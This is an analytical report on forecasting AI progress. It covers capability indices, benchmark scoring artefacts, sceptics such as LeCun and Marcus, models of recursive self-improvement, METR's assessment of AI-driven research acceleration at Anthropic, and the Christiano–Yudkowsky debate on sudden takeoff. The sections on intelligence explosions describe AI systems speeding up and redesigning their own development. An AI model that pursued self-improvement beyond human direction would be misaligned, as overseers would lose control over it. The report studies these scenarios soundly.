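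This unevenness may come from the training method. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer quickly, as in coding and mathematics. Nobody can quickly check whether a new line of research was worth choosing. Tasks that take weeks are more likely than short ones to involve such choices. If the difficulty of checking them persists, it will limit what language models trained this way can do in practice.

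### A faster rate without a jump

Epoch also combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index covers more fields than a time horizon does, but its points have no everyday meaning.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. If the speed-up is real, it is a rate change. The break has the same date as the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose method often detected a speed-up in artificial data that contained none. But the faster rate has lasted, since Epoch's estimate for September 2024 to September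 2026 is 14 points a year.

The best score shows no visible jump within the faster period. It rose by 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, about what a steady rate of 15 points a year would produce. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives a score of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released two days before Astra. Astra's two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress at that rate.

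A model would have to gain 150 points at once to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so a forecaster learns almost nothing from the absence of such a jump. Astra's actual gain was close to the expected gain, which is better evidence that it continued the trend.

The trend inside Anthropic may be different. METR examined the company's internal data and found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

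The unreleased models affect whether the change looks like a jump or a new rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the released models alone could show a single step up at Mythos, followed by the old rate of progress. But the unreleased models continue the steeper climb, which a single step would not explain. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, a mechanism that belongs with forecasts of self-reinforcing progress.

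Outsiders cannot fully check this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers easily verified tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index shows a milder difference. iXBT reports that it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The figures do not contradict each other, because one company can speed up without changing the industry's best score much, for instance if it starts behind.

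Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to all these rates in *General capability*, arguing that nobody has a scale on which each extra point represents the same gain in ability, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. If Epoch stretched the part of its index below the level of April 2024 by a factor of 1.9, every model would keep its rank, but the speed-up would vanish. The index can support a forecast of future index scores, but it can't establish by itself that ability is growing twice as fast.

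### Jumps that come from the measure

A poor scale can also make smooth progress look like a jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, which meant that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

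Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most of these jumps. Many tests gave credit only if the whole answer was correct. If an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability, its chance of a fully correct answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

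| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily down the left-hand column seems to learn nothing for a long time and then to acquire the ability quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden gains in arithmetic became gradual. In a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92 per cent of the apparently emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

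Wei and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility, but doubted that it explained every case. The jump can also matter in practice, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant. A forecaster who tracks the chance of getting each symbol right can see the rise coming, but will take it for a breakthrough if they track only complete answers.

The software around a model can have an even larger effect than the scoring. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, the player has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July.

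On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes the puzzle to the model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9 per cent with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long game. Both scores came out on the same day, so none of the 37-point difference is progress over time.

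The gain from July to September was 32 points in six weeks, measured by the Standard result, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure. Comparing July's 30.2 per cent with September's 99.9 per cent gives a gain of 70 points instead. Even 32 points is fast, but the record is only six months old and, like AlexNet's baseline, is too short to show what a normal gain would be.

A forecast about what a model can do without help from its maker's software should use the 62.7 per cent score, while one about the best complete system OpenAI can build should use 99.9 per cent, because that system includes the harness. The measure entry therefore has to name the harness as well as the test, or both sides of a bet on ARC-AGI-3 could claim to have won.

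## Forecasts of AI that need a new approach or a self-reinforcing speed-up

Some forecasters expect present methods to stop short of human-level AI, because they think language models lack something that only a new approach can supply. Such a prediction usually describes revolutionary change. Others expect progress to speed up, because AI systems will do more of the research that improves AI. This speed-up would not necessarily be revolutionary, since better versions of present systems could bring it about, but it does imply that progress will be faster than its past trend.

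### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), he wants AI to learn a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that it can use to predict what happens next. His proposed design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), is still a neural network, so adopting it would be evolutionary if the technology family is neural networks, but revolutionary if the family is language models that developers first train to predict text.

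In one argument, LeCun compares a language model with a small child, using figures given in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly two megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that a model can read more than anyone could in a lifetime and still know less than a child about how the world works.

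The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a child's view changes little from one second to the next and much of the visual data is repetition, whereas text is already condensed. Children who are blind from birth miss almost all of the visual data and still learn to speak and reason, although touch and hearing teach them about the physical world. Developers can also train models on video. The argument gives reason to expect systems trained only on text to be bad at physical tasks, but it does not establish a limit on what they can do with words, code or mathematics.

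LeCun has also claimed, in a podcast interview reported in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, that a language model has a gigantic memory and capacity for retrieval but does not invent new solutions. This claim is easier to check, and *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes two results that count against it. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a combinatorics problem he had been working on for several weeks, after a few hours and about 30 rounds of exploration. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to it.

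A definition of invention that excluded recombining known tools would exclude most of mathematicians' work. This weakens one reply LeCun could make, that the models only recombined known tools. It is harder to say whether a model can open up a new line of science rather than solve a problem someone else has posed, and Jeannot considers that unproven.

By October 2026 LeCun had narrowed his claim. IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界* reports that in Seoul he said language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but not at understanding the physical world. As evidence, he pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do tasks without training, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, whereas a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

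None of the results above contradicts this version. A forecaster should record it as a separate prediction, because it allows for successes in mathematics that the earlier claim seemed to rule out. It also allows for transformative AI, which by Karnofsky's definition could do scientists' work without being able to drive. But scientists do some of their work in laboratories, so weakness at physical tasks could still slow such a system down.

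### Marcus and hybrid systems

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks learn statistical patterns and fail unpredictably when a problem differs too much from their training examples. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he recommended combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the use of explicit rules and variables found in ordinary computer programs.

Marcus made his doubts checkable later that year, when he offered Elon Musk a bet about 2029. He named five things that AI would still be unable to do:

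- explain accurately what is going on in a film
- answer questions reliably about a novel
- cook competently in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Marcus would concede if AI managed at least three. The bet is not yet due, but AI is more likely to pass some of the five tests than others. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that computers can check automatically, such as writing code and formal proofs, whereas the cooking test requires a robot. Marcus could therefore lose the bet even if LeCun's claim about the physical world remained true.

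The article's claim of a "wall" has held up poorly, because METR's time horizons have kept doubling since it appeared. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better, because the tasks AI systems can complete 50% of the time are much longer than those they can complete 80% of the time.

Marcus has also cited recent progress as support for his own view. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he points out that newer models do better partly because they write and run ordinary programs while answering. Whether this is a new principle depends on whether we consider the language model, which works as before, or the complete system, which is now a hybrid of roughly the kind he recommended. If the hybrid is enough to overcome the limit, the limit is no reason to expect a long delay, because developers added the missing part within a few years and kept the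 neural network.

### The AAAI survey

The survey that sceptics cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on a report that drew on a survey of 475 others (AIhub, 2025). About 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. According to Van der Weij's online summary, 67 per cent of those surveyed worked in universities and 19 per cent in companies.

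The 76 per cent may not represent all 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31 per cent answered those on embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) (AAAI, 2025).

The survey's wording also means that someone who expects AGI to come from scaling plus many modest changes to the training or the software would answer "unlikely", even though they are predicting evolutionary change. The survey therefore doesn't show that three quarters of researchers expect a new working principle.

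The report names specific weaknesses, which The Decoder lists as long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past events, and causal reasoning. The length of tasks that AI can finish kept growing after the report came out, at least on METR's tidy tasks. It should have levelled off if planning had been a firm limit.

Developers have partly worked around the limit on memory without removing it. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when software managed which information stayed available to it. Chip makers did something similar when they put water under the lens of lithography machines, which let the complete system do more without a better lens. The workaround for memory may not go far enough, though, because a puzzle game is a much easier test of memory than a job that takes a person a year to learn.

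The panel's report partly agrees with LeCun about the physical world. Its chapter on embodied AI argues that an agent cannot learn how to act by passively reading text or watching video. But it also finds no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots so far, and suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks.

### Why a new approach could arrive late or suddenly

People often argue that human-level AI is far off because language models cannot reach it and someone must first discover a replacement. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, accepts a similar claim about language models but draws a more alarming conclusion. In the first part of *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that there must be a fairly simple way of learning that nobody has yet worked out, because the human brain uses it. People invented science, engineering and companies with brains that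 evolved before any of these existed.

Byrnes expects early versions of this approach to look unimpressive next to language models. He guesses that once one does something striking, researchers would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach AI that far exceeds people. He also expects it to need much less computing than language models do, so the world would already have enough chips to run it on a large scale.

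Thirty person-years of work would take ten researchers three years, or 100 researchers less than four months if they could divide it perfectly. If the true figure were 3,000 person-years, the same 100 people would need 30 years. Two forecasters can therefore agree that language models will fail but disagree widely about what happens after someone finds the replacement. Byrnes's figure is a guess about a technology that doesn't exist, so it can show that a sudden arrival is possible but not that it is likely.

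Past technologies give only limited support to Byrnes's view. New families usually start out worse than old ones, as he expects, but then they tend to need years of engineering. The first jets to set speed records were only slightly ahead of the propeller trend. Atlantic crossings support him better, because no one could have predicted aircraft from the record of liner speeds. If he is right, test scores for language models would similarly be almost useless for predicting when the new approach will arrive, so a forecaster would have to watch the people working on it.

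### When AI does the research

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea that machines could speed up their own improvement, now called recursive self-improvement, to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could then build a better one, and so on, in what he called an "intelligence explosion".

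No step in this process requires a new principle. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, uses the term "weak recursion" for a technology that is a key input into its own production, and notes that developers have long used AI to improve AI. If present language models write code, run tests and find small savings faster than people do, the same kinds of improvements will come sooner. The past trend depended on the research effort behind it, so it is a poor guide once that effort starts growing much faster.

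Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether the returns to software research, r, are greater or less than one. The returns are the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total work put into software research so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing.

To double efficiency, researchers have to multiply total input by 2^(1/r). Each further doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Doubling its efficiency also doubles how much research it does each month. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work at twice the speed, so:

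time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

The last column below assumes that the first doubling takes one year. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates. If r stayed at 2, the model would reach infinite efficiency after about 3.4 years, so r must eventually fall as software nears its limits. When r is below 1, progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research, because the difficulty of finding new improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

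### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is computing power. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. In the model, a workforce 1,000 times as large would shorten a doubling from a year to about nine hours. Even at r = 0.7, ten doublings would take less than three weeks.

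Those figures are not credible, because large training runs alone take weeks or months. Researchers also have to test their ideas on computers. If experiments take half of a project's time and thinking takes the other half, researchers who could think infinitely fast would finish only twice as quickly. Eth and Davidson consider the objections that discovering better algorithms may require fast-growing computing power and that training time may become a bottleneck.

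Small experiments might avoid part of the problem, unless the best ideas show their value only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, so an AI researcher limited to small tests could have underrated the transformer.

The model also assumes that AI does all the research. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology, argues in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that real self-improvement would require a system to enhance its own training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues report in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. As long as people do an essential part of the research, the speed of that part limits how fast the research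 as a whole can go.

Finally, r is hard to measure. Developers have increased their staff and their computing power at the same time, so it is difficult to tell how much of the progress came from each. A value estimated from people's past work may also not apply to AI systems doing research, which might be better at some parts of the job than at others.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

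Code counts and staff estimates are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to The Indian Express, staff who used its most capable internal model later estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

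Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research Claude leads, which GovAI describes as work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. GovAI gives the share as 26 per cent in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share doesn't measure how fast research advances. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead.

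A more direct measure is how fast the models improve. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained twofold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. In a separate assessment in November, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Hyperdimensional reports that shortly before that assessment appeared, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

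METR's figure is imprecise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up. Still, the main estimate is higher than at least one informed forecaster expected. Thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

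The cause is harder to establish. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Critics quoted by Hyperdimensional reply that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster than its models' abilities. Both claims can be true, because a company can also spend money on computing for experiments.

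Outsiders can't settle the matter from METR's redacted report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other companies develop AI faster. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which gave it a financial interest in appearing to make rapid progress.

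The futurist Ramez Naam makes the opposing case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in September. OpenAI's later figures, through October, look better for AI, but its agents still failed more often than they succeeded.

Experiments in which AI improves a model with little human help have so far produced small gains. Live Science describes a system, A-Evolve-Training, that tried different ways of training a 30-billion-parameter language model and used each round's results to plan the next. The model's test scores improved modestly after four rounds, which is too few to show whether the gains would grow or run out.

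The evidence supports a rate change at one company, probably caused by AI, but doesn't show that r is above 1. AI tools could double the speed of research once and then leave it at the new level. A self-reinforcing process would keep raising the speed, to three times the old rate and then four, without a matching rise in staff or computing. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a year of data from one company can't distinguish these two patterns.

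### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden progress

The longest-running dispute about self-improvement is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. They agree that AI could improve extremely fast once it matches people at everything, but they disagree about the period before that.

In a 2008 essay quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Yudkowsky argues that when an AI rewrites its own methods of thinking, its improvement should either stall or accelerate rapidly. Steady growth would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he considers unlikely. He also notes that chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of our DNA, which suggests that a fairly small change in design produced a huge change in ability during human evolution.

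The model above shows both the strength and the weakness of the argument about returns. Growth is perfectly steady only when r is exactly 1. But if r is between 0.9 and 1.1, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take between 7.7 and 14.5 years instead of 10. Progress could therefore look fairly steady over that range even if r is not exactly 1.

Christiano expects powerful AI to follow slightly less powerful AI that has already changed the world. An AI that can speed up research tenfold should come after one that can speed it up twofold, just as most technologies work somewhat before they work well. In this report's terms, he predicts a series of rate changes without a large discontinuity. He answers the argument from evolution by saying that natural selection did not consistently favour intelligence, whereas AI developers are steadily trying to produce it. Ability could rise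 suddenly when selection began to favour intelligence, even if a sustained effort would have raised it gradually.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* identifies two situations in which technologies jump. In the first, a physical fact means that nothing works until every part is in place, as with the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. In the second, so few people are working on a problem that one group can make several advances in quick succession, as the Wright brothers did. The second could apply to Byrnes's scenario, in which few people work on the approach that eventually succeeds, but not to language models, which receive enormous investment.

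Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a test. Christiano proposed one in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. World output has not grown nearly that fast, so the prediction remains open. Yudkowsky doubted that economic growth would reflect the change in time, because laws and habits could keep AI out of most industries until it was already extremely powerful.

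They did give different odds on one nearer event, that by 2025 an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent at most and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least two to one, because Yudkowsky gave success at least twice the probability. If Christiano had said exactly 8 per cent and Yudkowsky exactly 16, a failure would have favoured Christiano's forecast by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one. One success at those odds is modest evidence about a whole view of technology, and both men had thought success unlikely.

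The path to the result looks more like Christiano's picture. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold. Those systems relied on a formal language that a computer could check. The 2025 systems wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, a considerable change in method, but scored only seven points higher.

METR's assessment of Anthropic also fits Christiano's expectation that AI would speed up research somewhat before it could do all of it. But in 2008 Yudkowsky was describing an AI that rewrites itself, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The evidence so far comes only from before the point where Yudkowsky expects an explosion.

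## Turning the classification into dates and warning signs

A forecaster who can't tell whether a prediction needs evolutionary or revolutionary change can still put a date on it. They estimate how likely each path is to succeed in time, then weight each estimate by how likely that kind of change is to be needed. Most forecasts of advanced AI need this method, because the evidence doesn't settle whether present methods can reach human-level ability.

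### Combining the two paths

Take the prediction that AI will be able to do almost any intellectual job within ten years. "Present methods" here means language models that developers train much as they do now, including larger and better versions. The chance of arrival by the date is:

S × P + (1 − S) × N

- S is the chance that present methods suffice.
- P is the chance that they get there by the date, if they suffice.
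- N is the chance that researchers find and develop a new approach by the date, if present methods don't suffice.

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose S is 0.6 and P is 0.7. If AI needs a new approach, researchers have a 4 per cent chance of finding it each year and then need five years to develop it. They must therefore find it within the first five years. The chance that they don't is 0.96^5, or 0.815, so N is 0.185. The total is:

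0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.185 = 0.42 + 0.074, or about 49%

If S is 0.3, the total falls to 0.21 + 0.129, or about 34 per cent. Someone certain that present methods will fail (S = 0) should still give 18 per cent on these inputs.

The formula leaves out the possibility that a new approach arrives first even though present methods would eventually have succeeded, as when jets replaced piston engines that were still improving. If researchers were equally likely to find a new approach in that case, the 49 per cent would rise to about 53 per cent.

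### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Range | Total when S is 0.6 | Total when S is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that present methods get there in time, if they suffice | 0.4 to 0.9 | 31% to 61% | 25% to 40% |
| Yearly chance of a breakthrough | 2% to 8% | 46% to 56% | 28% to 45% |
| Development time | 10 years down to 2 | 42% to 53% | 21% to 41% |

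Changing S from 0.3 to 0.9 moves the total from 34 to 65 per cent. For someone who thinks present methods will probably suffice, S and P therefore affect the total about three times as much as the two breakthrough inputs. For a sceptic, the breakthrough rate and development time matter at least as much as P, so sceptics need a considered view of how new approaches arise as well as a list of what language models lack.

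The answer also depends on how far away the date is. If a new approach takes five years to develop, one that nobody has found yet can't contribute to a forecast for the next five years. Over 30 years, if P rises to 0.95, the totals are 83 per cent when S is 0.6 and 73 per cent when it is 0.3. The gap between the two views shrinks from about 15 points to about 10 because there has been time to find and develop the new approach the sceptic thinks is needed.

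The inputs are not fully independent. If AI begins to speed up its own development, as in the feedback model, it could simultaneously raise P, increase the breakthrough rate and shorten the development time.

### What could justify the breakthrough rate

The base rate of about 0.1 per cent a year for large jumps is a poor substitute for the breakthrough rate, because it counts leaps in performance, not new working principles. A forecaster could instead count changes of approach within AI. Suppose they decide that three changes as large as the one now needed have occurred in about 70 years of research. That gives 3/70, or about 4 per cent a year, but so few events are compatible with any rate from about 0.9 to 12.5 per cent. With S at 0.6, the total for that range is between 44 and 61 per cent. The count is also a matter of judgement, and a new approach might not lead to human-level AI. If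 only half of such changes would, the rate halves.

Tom Davidson's 2021 forecast gives a much lower figure. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), Davidson set aside everything known about how AI might develop and reasoned only from comparable past cases. He estimated an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, or about half a per cent a year over 15 years.

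Shah and colleagues also give reasons to expect few alternatives to current methods. Companies have spent heavily on chips and data centres for the current approach, and most AI researchers have trained in it. Work on alternatives is riskier and takes longer to produce results. However, they acknowledge that the rising cost of computing gives people more reason to look for cheaper methods.

Their argument about incentives is weakest when the breakthrough rate matters. They assume that present methods will keep producing progress, but N applies only if those methods fall short. If results began to disappoint, money and researchers would probably move to other ideas, so a forecaster could use a low rate for the next few years and a higher one later.

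### What could justify the development time

The development time depends on which event you count from. Jets entered service in 1944, 14 years after Whittle patented a turbojet in 1930 but only five years after the first jet flight. In AI, GPT-4 came about six years after the 2017 transformer paper. At the other extreme, Byrnes guesses that a new approach might need no more than 30 person-years of work after its first striking result.

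The breakthrough rate must count the same kind of event that the delay is measured from. Promising ideas are more common than working demonstrations but take longer to reach use. Someone who combines the rate for ideas with the delay for demonstrations will predict arrival much too early.

The worked example also counts only discoveries made from today onward, although the crucial paper may already exist. If someone was just as likely to have found the new approach in each of the past five years, without anyone recognising it, N rises from 0.185 to 0.335 and the total rises from 49 to 55 per cent.

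### Published dates for advanced AI

Current forecasts of advanced AI differ by about two decades. The earliest in the table below come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios and a forecasting model. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave members' median dates for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Each forecaster thinks the automated coder is as likely as not to arrive by their median date. In August the group reported slightly earlier dates.

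On the forecasting site Metaculus, a user called Anthony (2020) asked *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and about 1,900 people have answered. In October 2025 their combined estimate was June 2033, and in July 2026 it was October 2032.

The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the panel's answers in June 2026.

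| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (April) | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project (April) | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Same |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project (August) | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Same |
| Metaculus (July) | A single system that passes several tests, including a two-hour Turing test | October 2032 | None |
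| Superforecasters (June) | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI experts (June) | Same | 2050 | Same |

The AI Futures Project first stated its condition clearly in August, when it acknowledged that its members had made different assumptions about the condition.

#### How much of the gap comes from definitions

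An automated coder has to replace people in one occupation, while the panel's AGI has to outperform most professionals in every occupation. If AI had a 90 per cent chance of mastering each of ten occupations by some date, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of mastering all ten. Real occupations share many skills, so the real drop would be smaller, but AI still wouldn't meet the panel's definition until it mastered the hardest occupation.

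Metaculus users also forecast a less demanding milestone, which gives a rough measure of how much definitions matter. In July 2026 the site's list of AGI questions showed a forecast of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", about four years before its date for the first general AI system. Many of the same people probably answered both questions, so most of those four years come from the difference in definition.

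The stricter test is demanding. In Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on another forecasting site, judges can send text, images and audio for two hours and are told to expose the machine. A system that passed still might not be able to do a lawyer's or an engineer's job for a year.

A definition has to be measurable as well as demanding. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) contrasts most AI forecasts with one that worked. In 1995 a standard textbook extended a chart of chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Chess had an accepted rating scale, which general machine intelligence lacked.

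The conditions attached to a forecast also affect its dates. The panel's median chance of AGI arriving before 2100 was 80 per cent, on a question that lets the panellists decide whether it has arrived. If half of that 80 per cent falls before 2050, the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent, and its unconditional median date is later than 2050. The AI Futures Project's dates are also earlier than they would otherwise be, because they assume no delays from laws or voluntary pauses.

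#### How much comes from the two paths

Differing definitions don't explain all the disagreement between forecasts, because people also disagree about when the same event will happen. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview with him in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of roughly the same event by that date at a little below 30 per cent.

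People who disagree about whether present methods suffice could predict very different dates. We can find median dates from the worked example by assuming that present methods, if they suffice, have the same chance of success every year. A 70 per cent chance over ten years then means about 11 per cent a year.

| Chance that present methods suffice | Chance within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
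| 0.9 | 65% | 6.6 years |
| 0.6 | 49% | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 34% | 16 years |
| 0.1 | 24% | 20 years |

Two forecasters who disagree only about S could therefore give medians 13 years apart. The gap between Metaculus and the expert panel is about 17 years, so a disagreement about S could explain much of it. Neither group publishes its value for S, so we don't know whether it does. S alone cannot explain the AI Futures Project's dates. Even if S were 1, the median wait in this example would be almost six years, so Kokotajlo must also expect present methods to improve faster or think that an automated coder is much easier to build.

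Kokotajlo's calculation confirms this. The AI Futures Project's preferred method uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. If uplift is now 1.04, his lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

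The group also extrapolates METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this as some reason for more confidence. But all three extrapolate from the record of present systems, so they would all be wrong if those systems stalled before reaching the predicted capabilities. The group concedes that its members may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

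Halstead's final estimates leave more room for such a failure. The model put the chance of an automated coder at 70 per cent by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035, but he lowered these to 60 and 80 because the model's estimates seemed overconfident. The lowered figures imply a chance of about 24 per cent a year until 2030 and 13 per cent a year after that. The yearly chance should fall in this way for anyone unsure which path applies, because each year without success makes it less likely that present methods suffice. In the worked example, ten years without success would lower S from 0.6 to 0.36.

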